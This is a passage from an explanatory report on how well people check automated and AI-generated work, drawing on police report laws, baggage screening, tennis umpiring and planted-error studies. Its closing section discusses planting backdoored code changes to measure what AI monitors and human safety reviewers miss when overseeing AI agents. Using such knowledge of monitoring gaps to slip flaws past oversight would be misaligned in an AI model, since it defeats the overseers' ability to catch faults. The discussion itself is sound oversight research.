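The audit trail is less complete than its name suggests. The public defenders who sponsored the bill described a version that would also have identified anyone who changed a report, but the enacted law doesn't require this. It does require a record of the footage, which may be more useful because the report can be checked against it, at least for anything the camera captured. But the law doesn't require anyone to do that check, and it specifies no penalty for agencies that fail to comply.

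A police association opposed the bill. The California Legislature's analysis quotes the association's worry that the disclosure would imply that AI-assisted reports are less credible, and that defence lawyers would use it to attack officers who had checked their work properly. This is a real drawback for officers, but they might also check a report before signing it if a defence lawyer is likely to compare it with the footage.

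The public defenders said Draft One already had everything the bill required, while EFF pointed out that it kept no drafts. Axon's option to retain drafts seems to make compliance possible, but it is off by default, so a California department has to turn it on. A second setting deletes each draft along with the footage it came from. Axon warns departments not to use that setting if they must keep reports longer than evidence, as some California departments presumably must.

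Nobody appears to have published figures on how many departments comply, or on whether officers in California now correct more errors than before. Elsewhere the rules vary. King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, does not let police submit AI-assisted narratives to its prosecutors. San Diego's police department prohibited AI-written reports earlier in 2026, then in July asked for information about tools that could produce them (McWhinney, 2026, *San Diego Police Department Is Weighing Using AI to Write Police Reports*). In November, Grigg (2026) reported on an email to Arizona police agencies about disclosing AI in written narratives (*MCAO warns law enforcement about AI use in police narratives*).

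### Comparing the first draft with the final report

A supervisor or defence lawyer can compare a retained first draft with the signed report to see whether the officer changed anything. If the suspect agreed to a search in the draft but refused in the signed report, somebody evidently read that sentence.

An unchanged draft is harder to interpret. Suppose 30 of 100 drafts contain an error. Fifty drafts, including 15 of the faulty ones, go to officers who read carefully and correct every error. The other 50 go to officers who sign without reading.

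| | Changed | Unchanged and right | Unchanged and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 drafts read carefully | 15 | 35 | 0 |
| 50 drafts signed unread | 0 | 35 | 15 |

Of the 85 unchanged reports, officers read 35 and did not read the other 50. The drafts and signatures don't show which reports were read. Someone has to check the footage to find the 15 wrong reports.

The comparison is much more informative over many reports by the same officer. At the same error rate, the chance that 20 drafts in a row need no correction is 0.7²⁰, or less than one in a thousand. An officer who leaves 20 drafts untouched is therefore almost certainly not checking them, unless the officer handles unusually simple incidents. Because the software can't see what happened, most reports of any complexity should also need additions, which makes a long run of untouched drafts even more suspicious than the error rate alone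 would.

A minimum-change setting would make much of this evidence useless, because careless officers would also have to change something. Details that officers supply before the draft exists have the same effect, because Axon stores the fact that they typed or dictated something at that stage but not what it was. The law defines a first draft as text produced solely by AI, but some of the facts in it may have come from the officer, and the retained version doesn't show which. An officer who gave the software ten careful observations and then needed to change nothing could look like one who never read the draft.

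Departments could avoid most of these problems by regularly comparing a random sample of signed reports with the recordings and telling officers about these checks in advance. The law already requires departments to keep a record that identifies the footage to compare.

### Supervisors as second reviewers

In many departments a supervisor must approve a report after the officer signs it. A 2026 experiment by Adams and colleagues tested how well supervisors judge AI-assisted reports. They gave 80 reports from a randomised trial to 92 sergeants and more senior officers, who had spent an average of almost 22 years approving reports and didn't know which involved AI. The ACLU, a civil liberties organisation that opposes the technology, says officers had used Draft One for 20 of the 80.

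The supervisors could not tell which reports were AI-assisted. They rated those reports as less complete and also as less accurate (p = .038), with a drop in accuracy large enough to move a typical report from the 50th percentile to about the 36th. Yet they approved about 22% of the reports in each group. They approved few reports overall, but the faults they noticed in the AI-assisted reports did not make them reject more of those.

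The accuracy result needs some caution. Supervisors who weren't at the scene can judge only whether a report seems accurate. The researchers also tested six aspects of quality. If AI affected none of them, the chance of at least one p-value below .05 would be about one in four, assuming independent ratings. All six differences were in the same direction, but that is less striking than it sounds, because someone who dislikes a report will tend to mark it down on everything.

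Loafing doesn't explain the approval figures very well. The supervisors were evidently reading the reports, since they noticed a difference in quality, but the difference had no visible effect on what they approved. Adding their names to the form would probably not change that. They would need clearer criteria for rejecting a report, and access to the footage would let them check their doubts against it.

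### Does logging make people work harder?

Police logs are a form of electronic performance monitoring, in which employers use technology to record and analyse what their employees do. Ravid and colleagues (2022), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, combined 94 samples totalling 23,461 people. They found no evidence that monitoring improved performance, but it increased stress, whatever form it took. Workers had better attitudes towards monitoring that was more open and less invasive.

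In another meta-analysis from the same year, Siegel, König and Lazar found almost no correlation between monitoring and performance (−0.01) and a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress. Monitored employees also showed slightly more counterproductive behaviour, such as breaking rules or withholding effort, with a correlation of 0.09. That corresponds to less than 1% of the variation between people in such behaviour, and some employers may have started monitoring because their staff were already misbehaving.

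The pairs in Berlin who loafed while a computer logged their clicks may not have known about the log. Monitored employees usually know they are being monitored, so the meta-analyses count against the idea that a log would work if people knew about it.

An average effect near zero doesn't show that monitoring never works, because it can conceal gains in some jobs and losses in others. The studies cover monitoring that ranges from recording phone calls to counting keystrokes, and few of the jobs resemble reviewing AI-generated text. Harkins's experiments suggest that monitoring would help where the record allows someone to judge the quality of simple work, and would help little or not at all where it only shows that the person was busy. Draft One's logs are mostly of the second kind.

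### Two people on a face match, and a senior engineer on the code

The European Union's AI Act requires at least two people to check matches from systems that identify people at a distance, for example by comparing a face on a security camera with a database. They must have the necessary competence, training and authority, and must separately verify and confirm a match before an organisation acts on it. National or EU law can exempt police, border and asylum authorities where the requirement would be disproportionate, including in some cases where a false match could do the most harm. The requirement was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but the EU has moved to postpone it to December 2027.

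The word "separately" is promising, because independent checkers did better than collaborating ones in the rail-control experiment. But the Act doesn't explicitly require that the first person's answer be hidden from the second. An explanatory passage suggests that automatically recording the two verifications in the system's logs could be enough. Such a log would show that two people had each clicked "confirm", but if the second could see that the first had already done so, the log could look the same whether or not the second had studied the face.

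A software company might want the second reviewer to be more senior than the first. In March 2026 press reports claimed that Amazon had started to require senior engineers to sign off AI-assisted code changes by less experienced colleagues, which Amazon denied. Such a rule would bring in someone more likely to recognise a subtle fault. It would also give the junior engineer a capable partner to rely on, and the senior engineer would have to approve a queue of other people's code on top of their own work.

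## Accuracy scores for individual checkers: baggage screeners and tennis umpires

Airport screeners search X-ray images of bags for bombs and weapons, but real ones are so rare that a supervisor could watch a screener for years without learning how many that person would miss. Many airports therefore plant fictional threats among the real bags and record who finds them. This gives each screener an accuracy score, which a signature or a log can't provide.

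### A weapon that isn't in the bag

The technology is called threat image projection. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, describe how it worked at one European airport:

1. A screener logs in with a personal ID and inspects images for about 20 minutes before rotating to another position.
2. In about 3% of images, the software adds a stored X-ray picture of a bomb, gun, knife or other prohibited item to the picture of a passenger's real bag. It chooses the item and its position at random.
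3. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button.
4. The screen immediately shows whether the threat was fictional. If it was, the screener inspects the same bag again without it. If it wasn't, staff search the bag or test it for explosives.
5. The software records a hit or a miss, and over several months these add up to a hit rate, the share of planted threats that the screener caught.

Screeners also get instant feedback when they miss a planted threat, according to *Evaluating Artifact Effects in Threat Image Projection for X-Ray Baggage Screening* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2025). European Union rules require extra training for anyone whose hit rate falls below a threshold, and some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores.

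Baggage screening has all four links between a screener's name and their effort. The software records who was looking and what they should have found, the employer uses the result, and screeners know this while they work. The planted items also resemble what screeners are looking for, unlike the absurd errors that some police departments insert into AI-drafted reports.

### Do planted threats improve detection?

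At the airport that Buser and colleagues studied, 728 screeners responded to about 1.2 million planted threats over four years, and the average hit rate rose. Screeners may have become more skilled or more familiar with the planted images, or the airport may have chosen better recruits. The study had no comparison group working without planted threats, so the rise doesn't show that the scores made anyone more careful.

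Scoring can raise average performance without changing how anyone works, because poor performers leave. Hall, Afzali and colleagues (2022), in *What quality control mechanisms do we need for high-quality crowd work?*, ran two experiments with online workers who did small language and image tasks. Even minimal quality control drove away people who consistently did poor work, provided workers knew about it, and the kind of control seemed to matter little.

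Laboratory experiments give better evidence that planted items help people find real ones. In Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, 102 students searched for a T among L-like shapes. Only 10% of the ordinary displays contained a T, and students received no feedback on them. In one part of the session, the researchers added 50 displays with feedback, either scattered among the others or in a single run. Students then found significantly more of the ordinary Ts and took about 3.0 seconds, up from 2.8, to decide correctly that a display contained no T. False alarms stayed below 2.2% throughout.

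Later experiments in the same paper suggest that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, not from extra effort or feedback alone. People expect to find what they have recently found, whether or not anyone is judging them. Becker and colleagues also cite a study in which filming people as they searched improved their overall detection but did not remove their extra difficulty with rare targets. Being watched and expecting to find something may therefore help in separate ways.

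The benefit was also narrow. When students had to look for both Ts and Os, they improved most on whichever letter the researchers planted more often. Eye tracking showed that they inspected no more items than before but focused on shapes that resembled that letter. Planting wrong dates in AI-drafted reports might therefore make reviewers better at finding wrong dates but no better at noticing a missing safety warning.

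### Can screeners recognise the planted images?

Some screeners say they can spot planted threats because the images look artificial. A bomb may lie at an odd angle to everything else in the tray, or seem to pass through the solid heel of a shoe. If screeners were really detecting bad image editing, their scores would be a poor measure of their ability to find bombs.

Riz à Porta and colleagues tested whether visual faults made planted threats easier to find, using 83 professional screeners and 600 planted images from the airport where the screeners worked. Threats that seemed to pass through other objects were no easier to find. Threats shown at an odd angle were found more often, by about 6.5 percentage points, but only about one image in six had this fault. Without it, the airport's miss rate would have been about 12.8% instead of 11.7%. Screeners who relied entirely on odd angles would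 have caught only about a sixth of the planted threats, but the airport's screeners caught 88%.

A larger problem is that the software often puts threats into bags that are easy to search, while a real attacker would probably choose a cluttered one. When the researchers left out the simplest bags, the detection rate was about 10 percentage points lower. A screener's score may therefore allow a fair comparison with colleagues but overstate the chance of stopping a real bomb.

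Screeners could also remember particular weapons. The airport in the four-year study had two collections of about 1,000 images, and each collection showed roughly 250 items from four angles. The average screener saw 345 planted threats in six months. If the software used all the items equally and the collections did not overlap, a screener would have seen the same weapon once or twice a year. That seems too seldom for most weapons to become familiar, but screeners might remember an unusual one. The airport replaced at least 10% of the images every year.

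Covert tests, in which people try to smuggle real prohibited items through security, provide the best evidence that the scores reflect screeners' ability to catch real threats. Buser and colleagues compared planted-threat scores with the results of 1,184 such tests, of which screeners passed 79%. Screeners with better scores were more likely to pass. For a typical screener, a hit rate one standard deviation higher corresponded to a pass rate of roughly 85% instead of 79%.

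Covert tests are still necessary, partly because instant feedback can mislead screeners. A screener who flags a bag and learns that it contains no planted threat may wrongly conclude that the bag is safe.

### How many planted items make a fair score?

Suppose a reviewer of AI-generated documents catches 80% of errors in the long run. The score in any one month will differ from 80% by chance, and the usual measure of how much is the standard error:

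standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n),

where p is the true catch rate and n is the number of errors the reviewer meets. A reviewer who meets two real errors a month has a standard error of √(0.8 × 0.2 / 2) = 0.28, or 28 percentage points. With 100 planted items it is 4 points.

| Errors met | Standard error | Where about 95% of scores fall |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 28 points | Only 0%, 50% or 100% is possible |
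| 25 | 8 points | 64% to 96% |
| 100 | 4 points | 72% to 88% |
| 200 | 3 points | 74% to 86% |

Waiting for real errors to accumulate would not solve the problem, because a reviewer who encounters two a month would need more than four years to encounter 100. The employer would also have to find out about every error the reviewer missed.

Comparing two people takes more items, because both scores are uncertain. To distinguish a reviewer who catches 80% from one who catches 90%, each needs about

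(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.8 × 0.2 + 0.9 × 0.1) / 0.1² ≈ 196 items.

The 1.96 limits the risk of declaring a difference between two equally good reviewers to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a difference of this size. Distinguishing a reviewer who scores 85% from one who scores 90% takes about 680 items per reviewer.

The airport data give a similar figure using a different method. Buser and colleagues calculated the reliability of the scores, which is the share of the variation in them that reflects real differences between screeners rather than luck. About 100 planted threats per screener gave a reliability of 0.7, enough for a first indication. Researchers recommend at least 0.8 when a score has consequences for the person. That took an average of 214 threats, and a reliability of 0.9 took 481.

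The number of planted threats required also grew as screeners improved. In the first half-year, 93 were enough for a reliability of 0.7, but four years later it took 189, and more than half of the screeners had not seen that many. When nearly everyone catches more than 90%, screeners differ little and luck accounts for more of the ranking. The researchers suggest replacing the easiest images when the average approaches 90%.

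Scoring reviewers on a small number of items can lead to unfair decisions. Suppose 20 reviewers each have a true catch rate of 80%, and a manager retrains anyone who catches fewer than 75 of 100 planted items. On average, one or two of the 20 will be retrained purely because of bad luck.

Screeners can accumulate hundreds of results because they look at thousands of bags. A document reviewer who reads 20 files a day, 3% of them with a planted error, would need more than 300 working days to encounter 200 planted errors. Planting ten errors in each file would be quicker, but a tired or rushed reviewer may miss most of the errors in the same file, so ten errors in one file provide less information than ten errors spread across ten files.

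A small organisation might do better to score the whole team, which Harkins and Szymanski's experiments suggest could be enough to stop loafing. If ten reviewers each meet 20 planted errors, the team's catch rate is based on 200 results, although each reviewer's own score is based on too few to be very reliable.

### Tennis umpires and the more awkward mistake

Scoring people on thousands of test items can still change which mistakes they make without making them better at the task. Professional tennis offers evidence of this, from before and after umpires' mistakes became easy to expose.

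From 2006, players at many tournaments could challenge an umpire's decision about whether a ball had landed in or out. Hawk-Eye, a system of cameras that reconstructs the ball's path with an average error of 3.6 mm, then showed the landing point on a large screen. If the umpire was wrong, the whole stadium saw the correction. Umpires still made their first decision without seeing the Hawk-Eye result.

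*Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction* (Almog, Gauriot and colleagues, 2024) uses Hawk-Eye recordings of 698 men's matches. Of these, 109 came from tournaments where the system tracked the ball but players could not yet challenge calls. The recordings show where the ball landed in both groups of matches, including on calls that nobody challenged.

When their calls could be reviewed, umpires called "in" more often on the balls closest to the line. For balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line, the rate of mistaken "in" calls rose by 8.6 percentage points, from about 25%. For balls that landed up to 20 mm inside it, the rate of mistaken "out" calls fell by 4.1 points.

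Umpires probably moved towards mistaken "in" calls because these were less awkward to correct. When Hawk-Eye corrects an "in" call during a rally, the point is usually over and the winner is clear. But a mistaken "out" call has already stopped play, so the chair umpire must decide whether to award the point or replay it, and the players may dispute that decision.

For balls within 100 mm of the line, the raw figures were:

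| Per 100 close calls | Without review | With review, first decision | With review, after corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Out balls called in | 5.6 | 6.2 | 4.1 |
| In balls called out | 8.3 | 6.3 | 4.9 |
| All mistakes | 13.9 | 12.5 | 9.0 |

There is no sign that umpires treated Hawk-Eye as a capable partner and tried less hard. After adjusting for differences between matches, Almog and colleagues estimate that, on average, first decisions were wrong 1.1 percentage points less often with review, a difference that chance could explain. But for serves that landed within 20 mm of the line, the error rate rose by 7.3 percentage points.

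Changes in umpires' calls within matches support the idea that they were reacting to public correction. Umpires became more likely to call close balls in after Hawk-Eye reversed an "out" call, and less likely to do so after it reversed an "in" call, though the second reaction was weaker.

Other explanations remain possible. Umpires called "in" on about 43% of balls landing within 20 mm of the line without review, and about 49% with it. If roughly half of such balls really land in, umpires may have learned from Hawk-Eye that they had been calling too many out. Organisers also did not introduce review at random. When the researchers compared only tournaments observed both with and without review, the shift was about a third smaller and no longer statistically significant. But they cite two 2026 studies of baseball that also found that umpires adjusted their decisions under a similar challenge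 system.

The tennis records identify matches, not individual officials, and for the first couple of years Hawk-Eye's results did not count towards umpires' evaluations. The study therefore shows how people respond when others can see their mistakes, not how they respond to a personal score. A score that affected someone's job might cause a larger shift.

### Scoring misses and false alarms together

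The software at the airport Buser and colleagues studied scored screeners only on hits and misses. It also recorded how many bags they rejected that had no planted threat, but many of those contained a forbidden liquid or broke another rule, so the researchers could not treat them as false alarms. A screener could therefore have raised their hit rate by flagging more bags, which would have led to more searches and longer queues.

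The same could happen with documents. Suppose an organisation tests a reviewer with 100 planted errors and 100 passages known to be correct. At first the reviewer catches 80 errors and flags 10 correct passages. After managers start publishing catch rates, the reviewer catches 90 errors and flags 20 correct passages.

Psychologists separate skill from willingness to flag with a measure called d′ ("d-prime"):

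d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate),

where z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. Before the change, d′ is 0.84 − (−1.28) = 2.12. Afterwards it is 1.28 − (−0.84) = 2.12. The catch rate has risen by ten points, but the reviewer is no better at telling errors from correct text.

If 1% of 10,000 passages are wrong, the reviewer now catches 90 errors instead of 80 but wrongly flags 1,980 correct passages instead of 990. The extra flags may be worthwhile for drug doses but not for punctuation. The organisation should choose the balance between missed errors and false flags, because otherwise reviewers will favour whichever mistake causes them less trouble. If nobody discovers missed errors but authors complain about every mistaken query, reviewers are likely to flag too little.

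Airports can also measure false alarms by showing screeners stored images of whole bags, some harmless and some dangerous. This works for checked baggage because the screener can't see the real bag and so can't notice that the image doesn't match it. The same method would work for most documents.

### What individual feedback achieves in health care

Hospitals and clinics have tested individual feedback on a far larger scale than airports have. In "audit and feedback", someone measures how often health professionals follow a recommended practice and shows them how the result compares with a standard. *Audit and feedback*, a review by the medical evidence organisation Cochrane, covers 292 randomised trials, most of them with doctors.

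The typical effect was small, with a median improvement of 2.7 percentage points across 558 results from trials that compared feedback with no feedback. A quarter of the results showed no improvement or a decline, and another quarter showed a gain of at least 8.6 points. In an analysis that gave more weight to larger trials, the average gain was 6.2 points (95% confidence interval 4.1 to 8.2).

Cochrane found larger effects when:

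- people started from a low level of performance;
- the data described the individual, not the team;
- the comparison was with top performers or a benchmark;
- a respected colleague delivered the feedback, in conversation as well as in writing;
- it came with specific advice or a plan for improvement.

The advantage of individual data fits the loafing experiments, but comparing people with the average of all their peers made no clear difference. In Szymanski and Harkins's experiments, people worked harder when they simply expected to hear an average. Perhaps a doctor who learns that they are slightly above average sees no reason to change, while a student who expects to hear an average doesn't yet know whether they will be above or below it.

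Contrary to the reviewers' expectations, repeated feedback was associated with smaller effects. This doesn't necessarily mean that repetition is harmful, because the trials differed in many other ways. The whole list needs the same caution because it comes mostly from comparisons between trials. Many trials also combined feedback with training or reminders, and 39% had a high risk of bias.

Most of the trials tried to change which drugs doctors prescribed or which tests they ordered. Doctors can often do this simply by deciding to, whereas a reviewer who decides to catch more errors still has to find them. But the doctors weren't necessarily loafing, so they may have had less lost effort to recover than the pairs in the Berlin experiments, who checked about as much as people working alone when they expected individual feedback. An employer who introduces individual scores should probably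 expect a modest gain and measure whether it occurs.

### Planting errors in AI-generated work

Recent studies have used planted errors to measure how well people check AI-generated work. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 people each completed six short Python programming tasks with a coding agent. In two of each person's tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the visible tests did not detect. Participants were warned in the instructions that passing the tests did not guarantee correct code. They fixed 28 of the 71 defects with usable results, or 39%.

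They had little idea when they had missed the defect. In 79% of those cases, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. An outside score would have given them information they lacked.

After the first three tasks, participants saw how their solutions had performed. They fixed 28% of the hidden defects before this feedback and 51% after it. No comparison group continued without feedback, so the improvement may have had other causes. Participants had also had more practice by then and had good reason to suspect a trick. Their confidence barely changed.

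Any increase in vigilance may also be short-lived. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent's code had visibly failed, but only 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. The difference remained after the researchers adjusted for task difficulty, though the numbers are small.

The study also gives a reason not to replace scores with activity logs. People who fixed a hidden defect spent 62% of the task without typing, compared with 43% for those who missed it, presumably because they were reading and thinking. A manager who judged reviewers by how much they typed would have favoured those who missed the defect.

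Each person had only two hidden defects to find, which is enough to describe the group but not to rank its members. In *EduPanel*, Dong, Lin and Lee (2026) gave each reviewer more errors to catch. Twelve experts with teaching experience scored 12 educational videos on ten scales, then saw an AI system's scores and said how far they agreed with them. The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points on a five-point scale. They had told the experts to verify the AI's scores, but not that some were deliberately wrong.

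The experts caught 44% of the 26 planted errors and wrongly doubted 10% of the correct scores. They noticed 51% of the scores that were too generous and 40% of those that were too harsh. The catch rate is surprisingly low given that they had already scored every video themselves, which should have made a large disagreement easy to see. Some may have deferred to the AI or thought a two-point difference was a matter of taste. Even with 26 planted errors, an individual expert's catch rate would have a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

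The ICO's *Human review*, guidance from the UK's data protection regulator, lists "mystery shopping" exercises as an option for organisations to consider. These exercises give human reviewers of AI decisions deliberately misleading information. The guidance's expectations include manageable caseloads and a log of when and why reviewers override the AI. Such a log shows that reviewers sometimes disagree with the AI, but not whether they disagree in the right cases.

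*Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) proposes that AI companies test how they check their own AI agents' work by planting flaws, such as code changes with a backdoor, and measuring what share of them neither AI monitors nor human reviewers notice. Less than 0.01% of the agents' activity reaches dedicated human safety review.

That measure would score the whole system. The score could be good even if the human reviewers noticed almost nothing, because the monitors might catch nearly every planted flaw before the reviewers saw it. To learn what the reviewers would catch if the monitors failed, the company would have to send some flaws directly to them, mixed with enough correct work to measure how often they raise false alarms.
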